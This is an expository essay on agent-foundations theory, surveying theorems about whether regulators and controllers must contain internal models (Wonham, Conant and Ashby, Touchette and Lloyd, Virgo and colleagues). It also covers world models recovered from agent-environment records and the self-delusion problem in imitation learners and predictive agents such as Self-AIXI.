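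Finally, the theorem does not distinguish controlling from matching, even for the integrator, where the principle works best. A meter could receive the same error signal as the controller without being connected to the heater. If it stores a number n that starts at the same value as c and follows n' = n + e/4, where e is again the temperature error, then n always equals c. When the error reaches zero, n equals the heat loss, stays constant and meets all the conditions that c meets. The meter therefore contains the same internal model as the controller, even though removing the meter would not change the temperature and removing the controller would let the room go cold.

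### A filter that makes no use of its observations

Cognitive scientists often describe an internal model as a set of beliefs that the brain revises in light of evidence. A Bayesian filter revises beliefs in this way about a hidden state that changes over time. At each step, it combines its previous belief with a new observation to form a belief about the next state. Baltieri and colleagues ask whether a controller that satisfies the internal model principle can count as such a filter.

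Baltieri and colleagues first define a model of an autonomous system as a map from its states onto the states of a simpler system, such that updating and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then updating. Several states of the original system may map to one state of the simpler one. Under this definition, an autonomous controller models the whole system in its good regime, including the plant and the controller itself. Wonham's conclusion that it models the exosystem alone requires the further assumption that each state of the exosystem corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption strong and hard to motivate.

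They then prove that every such model has a Bayesian interpretation, in which beliefs are sets of possible states without probabilities. Suppose an environment cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, and a two-state controller switches state at every step. One controller state stands for the belief "the environment is at 0 or 2" and the other for "the environment is at 1 or 3". If the belief is correct before a switch, it is also correct afterwards.

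An ordinary filter that started with "0 or 2" and then observed a 0 would conclude that the next state is 1. The controller moves on to "1 or 3" whatever the observation was. To make this consistent, the interpretation replaces the environment's real rule with a vaguer one, under which 0 may lead to either 1 or 3. Observing a 0 would then not narrow the belief down, so the controller loses nothing by ignoring it. Baltieri and colleagues call this a simplistic form of filtering, because the belief changes over time but does not depend on the observations. If each controller state corresponds to only one state of the environment, the rule does not need to be made vaguer, and each belief contains a single possibility.

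The clock in Aberystwyth is also a filter in this sense. Its belief about Brighton is always a single hour, and would still be one if someone smashed the Brighton clock.

### A defence and a repair

A reader commented under *The Internal Model Principle* that the theorem seemed to assume its own conclusion. The objection has some merit. If γ is injective on L and K equals L, then the feedback structure condition and detectability hold automatically. In that case the conditions are equivalent to the conclusion, and the theorem only restates them.

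Harwood agreed that this was about right, but replied that Wonham and others also claim that the conditions hold naturally in actual working controllers. Harwood also accepts that the linear version describes useful regulators. The integrator supports this defence. Nobody has to supply the controller with the room's rate of heat loss, and an engineer who wants zero error under any constant heat loss finds that the controller has stored the right number. The zero-error states also have an obvious meaning there, whereas the rock's "good" states are good only because someone has labelled them so.

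The defence is convincing for systems already known to be regulators. But a selection theorem's conditions have to sort systems whose structure is not yet known, and the principle's conditions do this badly. The timer, the rock and the disconnected meter all meet them, while the thermostat does not unless someone chooses K to suit it.

In 2026 a fellow at Dovetail, a research fellowship in agent foundations, proposed a repair that puts the controller's plan into the joint dynamics. It drops the set of good states and the two conditions on the controller, and adds a map π that gives the controller's plan in each joint state. The plan must become the controller's state at the next step, so

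γ(α(x)) = π(x).

Someone who knows γ and π but not α can still infer that the next joint state after x has π(x) as its controller part, which narrows down what α could be. The controller's internal model is defined as this relation between each state and its possible successors. If every state has only one possible successor, the controller is an exact model of the system.

The paper applies the definition to two clocks with two positions each. They have four joint states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible update rules. Knowing that the first clock always flips leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. If one also knows that aligned clocks stay aligned, the next state of an aligned pair is certain.

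The definition is not very informative for the thermostat. The thermostat and the room together have ten states. If we know only the thermostat's plan, each state has five possible successors, one for each temperature, so the plan alone gives no information about what the heater does to the room. If we also know that the system stays in its two-state cycle, we can predict the successor of each state in the cycle with certainty, but most of that information comes from knowing the cycle.

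The author acknowledges these limits. The repair's conclusion only applies its last assumption, which leaves nothing to prove, so the author suggests treating the repair as a definition. It doesn't require the controller to achieve anything, and it leaves optimisation and randomness for later work. It also still doesn't cover actions. The timer and the wall clock have the same plan, 1 − m, which leaves five possible successors for every joint state in both cases, although only the timer switches a heater.

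## Regulators modelled with actions

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby proved a theorem about regulators that choose between several outputs. Wonham's abstract theorem, which leaves actions out, came six years later. Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three main variables: the state s of the system, an event a in the regulator, and an outcome z that s and a determine together. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The regulator is the hunter's brain, the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. An action in this theorem can therefore be any event in the regulator that helps determine the outcome.

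### The simplest optimal regulator

Conant and Ashby specify a regulator by p(a | s), the probability of each action in each state of the system. This is a policy. They call it optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

is the average uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. By this measure, a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

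Suppose the room is equally likely to start at 1 or 3 degrees, and the outcome is its next temperature. A regulator that heats at 1 and stays off at 3 always brings the room to 2, so the entropy is 0. A regulator that always heats brings the room to 2 or 4, which gives 1 bit. A regulator that sets the heater by tossing a coin brings the room to 0, 2 or 4, which gives 1.5 bits.

According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulators take exactly one action in each state of the system, so a = h(s) for some function h. To prove this, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a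 given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them in each state does not change the outcomes, and it leaves a regulator described by the function h. The proof depends on comparing different actions in the same state, which the internal model principle's fixed update rule does not allow.

The paper's title overstates this result. A regulator with two identical "on" buttons can choose between them at random and still be optimal, and Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators are not models, only "unnecessarily complex". Their definition of a model is also weak. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that a regulator would count as a model if it copied the system's state to its output. A switch that is always off would also count if the room starts at 0 or 1, because the room goes to 0 from both when the heater is off. Wentworth adds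 that the proof assumes the regulator knows s perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model, and that an efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. They had in mind regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance before it does any harm. For example, a cow's nervous system senses icy air at the skin and reacts before the blood has cooled. A regulator that reacts only to errors has to let some errors happen first. The thermostat in the room is this inferior kind, but the one in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) measures random temperature fluctuations outside.

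In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some information about the system, stores part of it, and later receives more information, which determines which of many decision problems it faces. It has to act optimally while storing as little as possible. Suppose that any two different sets of beliefs about the system require different actions in at least one of the problems. The stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes' theorem assigns to the system's possible states. If only one action were available, the regulator would not need to store anything, because no problem could require different actions.

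*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original result to regulators that minimise entropy with imperfect knowledge, a case Wentworth had left open. Nayebi makes the related complaint that classical results in control and reinforcement learning show that an optimal controller can use a model, but not that it must. Nayebi uses a family of tasks to show that a model is necessary.

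### What one bit of observation can achieve

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) starts from the difference between measuring a system and acting on it. A measurement lowers the system's entropy only for those who know the result. For example, reading a thermometer makes someone less uncertain about a room without changing the room. Lowering the entropy for everyone requires a controller that acts on the system.

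In this model, a system goes from state x to state x' while the controller is in state c. Each value of c has its own table of probabilities, p(x' | x, c). An action is therefore a whole rule for changing the system, like the "heater on" row in the room's table. The controller's state both holds what the controller has observed and selects the rule.

A blind controller chooses c independently of x, while an observing controller can let c depend on x. The entropy that a controller removes is ΔH = H(X) − H(X'), and Touchette and Lloyd prove that

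ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C).

Here I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's, and ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. Each bit of observation raises that maximum by at most one bit.

Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Whenever an observing controller selects a particular value of c, it does exactly what a blind controller fixed at c would do, but to a narrower range of starting states. It can therefore remove no more than ΔH_blind from the entropy left once c is known, which is on average H(X) − I(X; C). The final entropy is then at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_blind, and rearranging gives the bound.

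If the temperature of the room at 1 or 3 had no upper or lower limit, each heater setting would move every temperature by one degree and never merge two of them, so a blind controller couldn't remove any entropy. The thermostat removes 1 bit, so its setting must carry at least 1 bit about the temperature, and it carries exactly 1. In the original room, which stops at 0 and 4, leaving the heater on sends both 3 and 4 to 4, which removes 1 bit if those two temperatures were equally likely. This raises the baseline to 1 bit, so the thermostat's success no longer proves that it observes anything.

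The blind controller gets an easier start than the thermostat because the bound would be false if both had to start from the same distribution. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a player tries to match a hidden string of five binary digits. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose that only two strings are possible, each with probability one half. A player who sees the string always guesses correctly, removing the one bit of uncertainty. A blind player can only guess one of the two, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.48, so one bit of observation makes a difference of 3.48 bits. If the string is known in advance, however, a blind player can guess correctly and keep the entropy at zero, so the baseline is 0 and the bound holds.

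*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) presents the bound as a selection theorem for the agent structure problem, because a large enough drop in entropy proves that a policy's actions depend on the state of its environment. The bound is often weak, guaranteeing much less information than the policy has. In a milder game, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, and the baseline reduction is 1 bit. A player who sees four of the five digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. Subtracting the baseline from that drop guarantees only 1.17 bits of information, although the player has 4. Testing the same player only on strings that end in 1 raises the guarantee to 3 bits.

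Information also does not guarantee success. A player who sees all five digits and always guesses the opposite of each has 5 bits of information about the string but never changes it. To succeed, the player must also choose actions that suit the rules of the game, and *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could detect that kind of knowledge. For the thermostat, the bound concerns what its setting reveals about the present temperature, not whether anything inside it represents the effect of heating.

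### An agent and its environment as two machines

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these agents with Conant and Ashby's idea by redefining what it means to have a model. In their definition, having a model means that an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent that change as a reasoner's would.

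Their agent is a Moore machine, which consists of a set X of states and two functions:

- a readout r: X → A, which gives the action for each state;
- an update u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the present one and a sensor reading.

The environment is a Mealy machine, with a set Y of states and a single function e: Y × A → Y × S. This takes the environment's present state and the agent's action, and gives the environment's next state and a reading. In each step the agent acts first, the environment changes, and the agent updates last:

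(x, y) → (u(x, s), y'), where (y', s) = e(y, r(x)).

The action channel is the second argument of e. Virgo and colleagues use two kinds of machine only so that all this fits into one step. Moore machines are not inherently more agent-like than the other kind.

The observer also chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y). Because G covers pairs, the goal can concern the environment, as with a thermostat, or the agent's own condition, as with an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R, meaning a non-empty subset of G that the pair never leaves once it is inside. Virgo and colleagues then read the agent's beliefs off R:

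ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

An agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). These beliefs have no probabilities, as in the filter that Baltieri and colleagues describe.

To count as beliefs, they must change sensibly. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), takes the action r(x) and then receives the reading s. The person can work out where the action would lead from each of those states and discard any result that doesn't fit the reading. The person may also forget some of what is left, which makes the belief vaguer but never wrong. The belief map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s,

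{y' : e(y, r(x)) = (y', s) for some y in ψ(x)} ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The left side is the sharpest belief the person could reach, and the right side is the belief that ψ assigns to the agent's next state. The action r(x) appears on the left because the environment's next state depends on it. If a reading is impossible under the present belief, the left side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

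Virgo and colleagues also define φ(x) as the set of environment states that satisfy the goal when the agent is in state x. In their main theorem, Theorem 3.4, they show that an agent is a good regulator with the sets G and R if and only if ψ is consistent, some state has a non-empty belief, and every belief lies within the goal, meaning that ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x). The proof matches these conditions with the three requirements on R.

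- R has a member exactly when some ψ(x) has one.
- R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).
- The pair never leaves R exactly when ψ is consistent.

For the third, staying in R means that if y is in ψ(x), then y' is in ψ(u(x, s)). Collecting all the y' that come with the same reading s gives the consistency condition. The theorem needs no further assumptions because the beliefs and the regulating set express the same information.

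### The beliefs of a thermostat

In the room, let 1, 2 and 3 be the good temperatures. Call the thermostat's two states "heat" and "rest". It follows its usual rule, but senses the temperature after each action instead of before. One regulating set is

R = {(heat, 1), (heat, 2), (rest, 3)}.

From (heat, 1) the room warms to 2, and the pair then alternates between (heat, 2) and (rest, 3) as usual. The beliefs are therefore ψ(heat) = {1, 2} and ψ(rest) = {3}.

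| State and belief | Action | Reading | Sharpest new belief | Next state and its belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, {1, 2} | on | 2 | {2} | heat, {1, 2} |
| heat, {1, 2} | on | 3 | {3} | rest, {3} |
| rest, {3} | off | 2 | {2} | heat, {1, 2} |

In the second row, a person who thinks the room is at 1 or 2 and turns the heater on expects to find it at 2 or 3. A reading of 3 rules out 2, and the thermostat's next state corresponds to exactly the belief {3}. In the first and third rows, the reading shows that the temperature is 2, but the thermostat has only one state for 1 and 2, so under the interpretation the thermostat forgets which of the two temperatures it was.

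Suppose someone cuts the wire to the heater. The thermostat's sensor and update rule stay the same, but from 1 or 2 the room now cools to 0 or 1. After a reading of 0, the thermostat stays in "heat", but the belief for that state doesn't include 0, so the belief map is no longer consistent. No other choice of R helps, because without heating the room always ends up at 0, which is outside the good set.

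Other regulating sets exist while the wire is intact, and nothing in the thermostat or the room determines which set is right. The smallest is {(heat, 2), (rest, 3)}, which makes the thermostat certain of the temperature in both states. The largest adds (rest, 2) to R. A thermostat that starts at (rest, 2) lets the room cool to 1 and then heats it, so the system never leaves the good set. The largest set gives ψ(heat) = {1, 2} and ψ(rest) = {2, 3}.

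The timer's states are also named "heat" and "rest". If it starts in "heat" with the room at 1 or 2, or in "rest" with the room at 2 or 3, the room always stays between 1 and 3. If it starts in "heat" with the room at 3, the room goes to 4. The four starting pairs that keep the room between 1 and 3 form the timer's largest regulating set, which is the same as the thermostat's. By the theorem, the timer is therefore also a good regulator, with the same belief map.

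The two devices differ in how they use a reading. In "heat", with the belief {1, 2}, both turn the heater on and may then sense 2 or 3. The thermostat's next state depends on which value it senses. The timer goes into "rest" in both cases, and its new belief, {2, 3}, is what someone who knew about the heating but had not looked at the reading would expect. The consistency condition allows this because it permits forgetting.

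### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues discuss an even simpler regulator, a doorstop. It has one state, one possible reading and one possible action, which is to stay in place. Its single belief is the whole regulating set, R, and never changes. This belief remains correct because if the environment is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step. The doorstop therefore "has a model" of its environment, however complicated the environment is.

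Requiring at least two actions, as Abel and colleagues do in their definition of an interface, would exclude the doorstop but not the timer, which has two actions and uses both. It would also not exclude a thermostat whose switch does nothing. Suppose the temperature in a room with no heater goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 2 by itself. A thermostat in this room goes through the same states as before, so R is still a regulating set and the beliefs are still {1, 2} and {3}. The thermostat therefore counts as a good regulator, although the temperature would be the same without it.

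The theorem includes an action channel but uses too little of it to exclude such cases. The original room's rule covers ten combinations of temperature and heater setting, but checking the thermostat's beliefs took only three of them: on at 1, on at 2 and off at 3. The consistency condition depends only on the action that the agent takes in each state, not on where another action would have led. Conant and Ashby's proof does compare alternative actions, and Touchette and Lloyd's baseline covers every action that a blind controller could take. But the switch that is always off still satisfies Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the comparison shows only that no other action would do better.

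Virgo and colleagues do not regard the doorstop as a counterexample. They reply that models can be more or less trivial, and that any theorem about every good regulator has to cover doorstops. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's beliefs would change with each discovery, because solving the case depends on a long exchange between the detective's state and the world's. Many artificial-life creatures fall in between, relying partly on what they sense and partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave anyway. For the same reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

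This reply explains the apparent counterexamples well, but it doesn't yet provide a test. Baltieri and colleagues called a model trivial if it and the rest of the system never affect each other, so that its state gives no information about the rest. The embodied theorem has no comparable definition of triviality, which is left to later work. An obvious candidate for a test is whether different readings that the agent considers possible lead it into different states. With the set R in the table, the thermostat passes and the timer fails. But with the smallest regulating set, the thermostat is certain of the temperature and therefore of the next reading, so it fails too.

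Virgo and colleagues accept that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the regulating set. They do not think this makes the choice arbitrary, because the patterns that allow an interpretation are real features of the system. They suggest one might remove this dependence by studying every possible choice at once, scoring the choices numerically, or finding biological reasons to prefer some goals, such as an organism's own survival. For the thermostat, studying every choice of the regulating set R would mean comparing three sets, and the sensor would matter in two of them.

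## What a record of agent and environment together leaves out

An undisturbed run of the thermostat contains only two of the room's ten combinations of temperature and heater setting, on at 2 degrees and off at 3. Someone who has only the record of that run can predict its continuation perfectly. Whether they can predict anything else depends on what they are trying to predict, and Baltieri and colleagues, in their work on world models, distinguish three possibilities for the same set of actions and observations:

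- the environment channel gives future observations for any sequence of future actions;
- the agent channel gives future actions for any sequence of future observations;
- the joint process gives actions and observations together, as the running pair produces them, and takes no input.

Each of the three has its own smallest adequate model. To build one, Baltieri and colleagues group all possible histories by the forecasts they lead to. Each group is one state of the model. This method comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much a process has to store about its past to produce its future. It requires no knowledge of the hidden machinery on either side.

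The three models can have very different states because "the same forecasts" means something different for each. For the environment, two histories count as equal only if they give the same probabilities for observations under every sequence of future actions, including sequences the agent would never choose. For the agent, they must give the same probabilities for actions under every sequence of observations. For the joint process, they need only give the same probabilities for what the agent and environment will actually do together.

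### Resetting and holding

In the paper's main example, the environment has a hidden state, 0 or 1. Action 0 resets the state by a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the state. Suppose the reading is wrong one time in ten.

The controller has three memory states, α, β and γ. In α it resets and moves to β. In β it holds, then moves to γ if the reading was 1 or to α if the reading was 0. In γ it holds once more and returns to α. It therefore never holds more than twice in a row.

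An observer who wants to predict readings under any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. After a reset and a reading of 1, the odds that the hidden state is 1 are 9 to 1. Each further hold with a reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine, to 81 to 1, then 729 to 1, and so on without end. The probability that the next hold will produce another 1 is different each time (about 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899 for the first three), so the observer needs a separate state for each of these histories.

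The agent model needs only three states, one for each memory state of the controller. The joint model needs five:

| Controller's memory | Probability that the hidden state is 1 | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant, since a reset comes next | reset |
| β | 0.9 | hold |
| β | 0.1 | hold |
| γ | 0.988 | hold |
| γ | 0.5 | hold |

The long runs of holding that made the environment model infinite never happen here, so the joint model doesn't have to account for them. A small model learned from an agent's behaviour may therefore be a model of the agent and environment together, and contain very little about the environment itself. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that people who study the insides of trained AI systems have to ask which of the three channels an internal state would be a belief about before asking whether it is a belief.

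### An action that never occurs

One can also try to recover a model of the environment from the joint process. If h is a history, a an action and o an observation, then

P(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

This works for any action that the agent sometimes takes after h. For an action that it never takes, both numbers on the right are zero and the fraction is undefined. Baltieri and colleagues handle this case by adding a failure symbol to the possible observations. The model returns this symbol when asked about an unsupported action, meaning one with zero probability in the running loop, and for every later question in the same sequence. They call this a support-restricted environment model.

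In the example, this model has six states. Five correspond to the joint states, and the sixth is a failure state that the model never leaves. Asking about a hold when the controller is in α leads to the failure state, and so does asking about a reset when the controller is in β or γ.

The failure symbol also appears for half of the questions one could ask about the thermostat's undisturbed cycle:

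| Present temperature | Heater | Next temperature by the room's rule | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | on | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | failure |
| 3 | on | 4 | failure |
| 3 | off | 2 | 2 |

The full environment model of the room has five states, one for each temperature. The joint model has two, and the restricted model has those two plus the failure state. The joint model is enough to calculate the temperature a thousand steps from now, or how often the heater will run, as long as nobody interferes. But it can't predict what would happen if the heater stayed off at 2 degrees, even with more data of the same kind.

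Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one. If two histories have the same joint state, they give the same probability to every next pair of action and observation. Dividing by the probability of the action then either gives the same forecast for both or fails for both. The same argument applies at each later step, so every joint state belongs to exactly one ordinary state of the restricted model. The restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model. The restricted model doesn't always determine the joint one, because the division removes how likely the agent was to take the action. If two histories differ only in the probability that the agent holds, 3/4 after one and 1/2 after the other, they have different joint states but the same restricted state.

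The same theorem holds for the agent with actions and observations swapped. This explains why the thermostat and the timer are hard to tell apart. Their undisturbed records are identical, so they have the same joint model and therefore the same restricted models of both agent and environment. Only their unrestricted agent models differ. The thermostat's model needs one state, because future readings alone determine its future settings. The timer's model needs two, because its settings depend on where it is in its cycle. Finding this difference requires readings that the cycle never produces, as in the test with the open window.

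The unreliable thermostat from earlier, which breaks its usual rule one time in four, would leave a more informative record, including steps with the heater off at 2 degrees. The division would then correctly give 1 as the next temperature. But if an agent knows something that the record leaves out, the division can be wrong about what an action would do, even when the agent takes every action often.

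### Taking one's own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. Each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert learns which box has it and always opens that one. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

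A model trained on this record gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, since

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Now suppose the model has to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. It chooses a box at random, following its own forecast, and adds the choice to the history. By the same formula, it then predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it chose, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model treats its own output as evidence about a hidden cause that didn't influence that output.

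The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. In the formula, this means dropping the factor for how likely the expert was to open box 1 given the location of the prize, which leaves

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = 1/2.

The prize or frog inside still counts as evidence in the usual way. The system can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues note that control theory and reinforcement learning avoid the delusion automatically. Both fields treat an action as an input that selects which rule the environment follows, rather than as an event with its own probability.

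#### Five arms

The delusion can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five arms. One arm pays out with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Their expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm has to find it by playing.

If the imitator counts its own pull as an expert's, the pull alone makes it six times likelier that this arm is the best rather than any given other arm (0.6 / 0.1). A payout multiplies the odds by a further three (0.75 / 0.25), and a failure divides them by three. The combined effect on the odds is as follows:

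| Result of the pull | Own pull counts as evidence | Own pull counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| Arm doesn't pay | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

When the imitator counts its own pulls as evidence, pulling an arm makes it more confident in that arm even when the arm doesn't pay. In two of three such runs of twenty rounds, it settled on a bad arm. In one of those two, it pulled the bad arm 19 times, although the arm paid out only five times. In the three runs that treated pulls as interventions, the imitator tried more arms early on and pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds. Treating pulls as interventions is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard technique that draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

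#### What the remedy requires

Treating an action as an intervention requires knowing the causal order. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice would be good evidence about the prize, and the model's certainty would be correct. The joint probabilities could be the same in both cases, so a record of choices and prizes isn't enough to determine which formula to use.

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a system to treat its actions this way. The system predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own action, which is added to the history. The expert, who knows the hidden cause, says what they would have done at that point, and training adjusts the system's prediction towards that answer. Training never rewards or penalizes the action the system took.

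This method needs an expert who can respond to situations the system has created, which a fixed set of demonstrations can't do. If the system opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the demonstration doesn't include what would have happened next. Switching to a demonstration that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different place in that one. This problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence, and Ortega and colleagues considered it open in 2021.

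The delusion does not arise if the history already reveals the hidden cause, and it matters little if observations soon reveal it. It is more serious when a system's output is hard to check. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that has to say who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was. When the model continues the text, it may therefore treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the mistake with more confidence.

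### Learning from one's own record

Douglas and colleagues found a related problem that concerns a system's own future behaviour rather than a hidden fact about the world. In their example, a player chooses between a diamond and a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win only if they keep choosing diamonds, which a quarter of them do, while half of those who start with a heart win. A third of winners therefore started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A common way to turn a predictor into an agent is to ask it what a winner would do, and here it would start with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would keep choosing diamonds, as the winners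 did, and always win. It usually avoids the best first move because its predictions are based on random players, who make worse later moves than it would.

Retraining the model on its own games removes this error. In the first batch of these games, a third start with a diamond and all of these win, while two thirds start with a heart and half of these win. The winners are evenly divided between the two first moves, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, giving probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining brings the policy as close as one likes to the best one, and their experiments with small neural networks on simple games are consistent with this. But retraining can't add an action that the original players never took. If nobody had started with a diamond, no winner would have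 either, and the probability would stay at zero.

Retraining also removes the delusion about the boxes. Once the record consists of the model's own random choices, half of them end with a frog, and the ordinary conditional probability of a prize is 1/2. The hidden cause no longer influences the choices in the data, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. This works only if the new data include the real contents of the boxes. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own text without outside correction will only confirm its delusions.

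### Agents that predict their own actions

After retraining, a system's record contains its own behaviour, which it can learn to predict just as it predicts the rest of the record. Some theorists have built agents based on these predictions.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses each action by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI keeps two weighted mixtures of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It works out how good each action would be if it then behaved as its policy mixture predicts, and takes the best one. This choice becomes new data for the policy mixture, which gradually learns to predict these improved choices, so learning replaces most of the search. In experiments with practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better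 than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-AIXI avoids the delusion about the boxes because it keeps the two mixtures separate. Its own actions change its beliefs about its policy, but only observations change its beliefs about the environment. After opening box 1 and before looking inside, it still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the prize being there.

The proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI rests on conditions that are hard to check. The agent's real policy has to be among the policies it considers. Its shortfall from the best possible value must also not be much larger after actions it wouldn't choose than after those it would. This second condition again concerns parts of the environment that the agent may never visit. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds in all but exotic cases. Kim and Lee regard the assumptions as unjustified and modify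 the agent so that it occasionally acts at random, which gives every action a nonzero probability. The modified agent provably comes close to optimal without those assumptions.

#### One mixture for everything

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately give up the separation. Their agents keep a single mixture of "universes", each a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations. A universe is thus a joint process in the sense of Baltieri and colleagues. Such an agent treats each of its actions as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about everything else in that universe.

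This inference, which Ortega and colleagues call a delusion, is not always wrong. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention assumes the copy will cooperate with some fixed probability p, whatever it chooses itself. Its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the copy to make the same choice, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, as does its copy, and each gets 2.

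The imitator's choice of box has no connection to the prize, whereas the two copies run the same program, so one copy's choice indicates the other's. Treating the action as an intervention discards this evidence in both cases, which helps with the boxes but, judged by the two copies' payoffs, hurts in the dilemma. Defenders of this treatment reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. This is an old dispute between causal decision theory, which values an action for what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which values it for what it indicates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that one natural way of defining Self-AIXI's values makes it a causal decision theorist that looks one step ahead.

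Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents are equivalent to ones with separate mixtures if the initial probability of every universe is the probability of its policy times that of its environment. But a preference for simple hypotheses links policies to environments, because a universe in which two players share a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Linked beliefs also give better predictions on average when the initial probabilities are right. For example, if the only possible universes are one where both players cooperate and one where both defect, an agent that knows this needs one bit to identify the right one, while an agent that treats the two players as unrelated needs two.

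### What a single mixture can know about untaken actions

An agent that learns from its own actions needs the true universe, including itself, to be among its hypotheses, or at least needs its mixture never to assign a history less than a fixed fraction of its true probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of truth and prove that the agent's predictions then converge on the truth. The imitator choosing among five arms has no grain of truth, because all five of its hypotheses describe an expert who knows the best arm, while the imitator itself is guessing.

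The condition is hard to meet for an agent that considers every computable universe, because planning over all of them is uncomputable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI with a single mixture for the whole history and prove that it fails in several ways as a model of an agent inside its world. According to Meulemans and colleagues, it fails because its set of hypotheses doesn't include its own behaviour. They avoid this problem by constructing an idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

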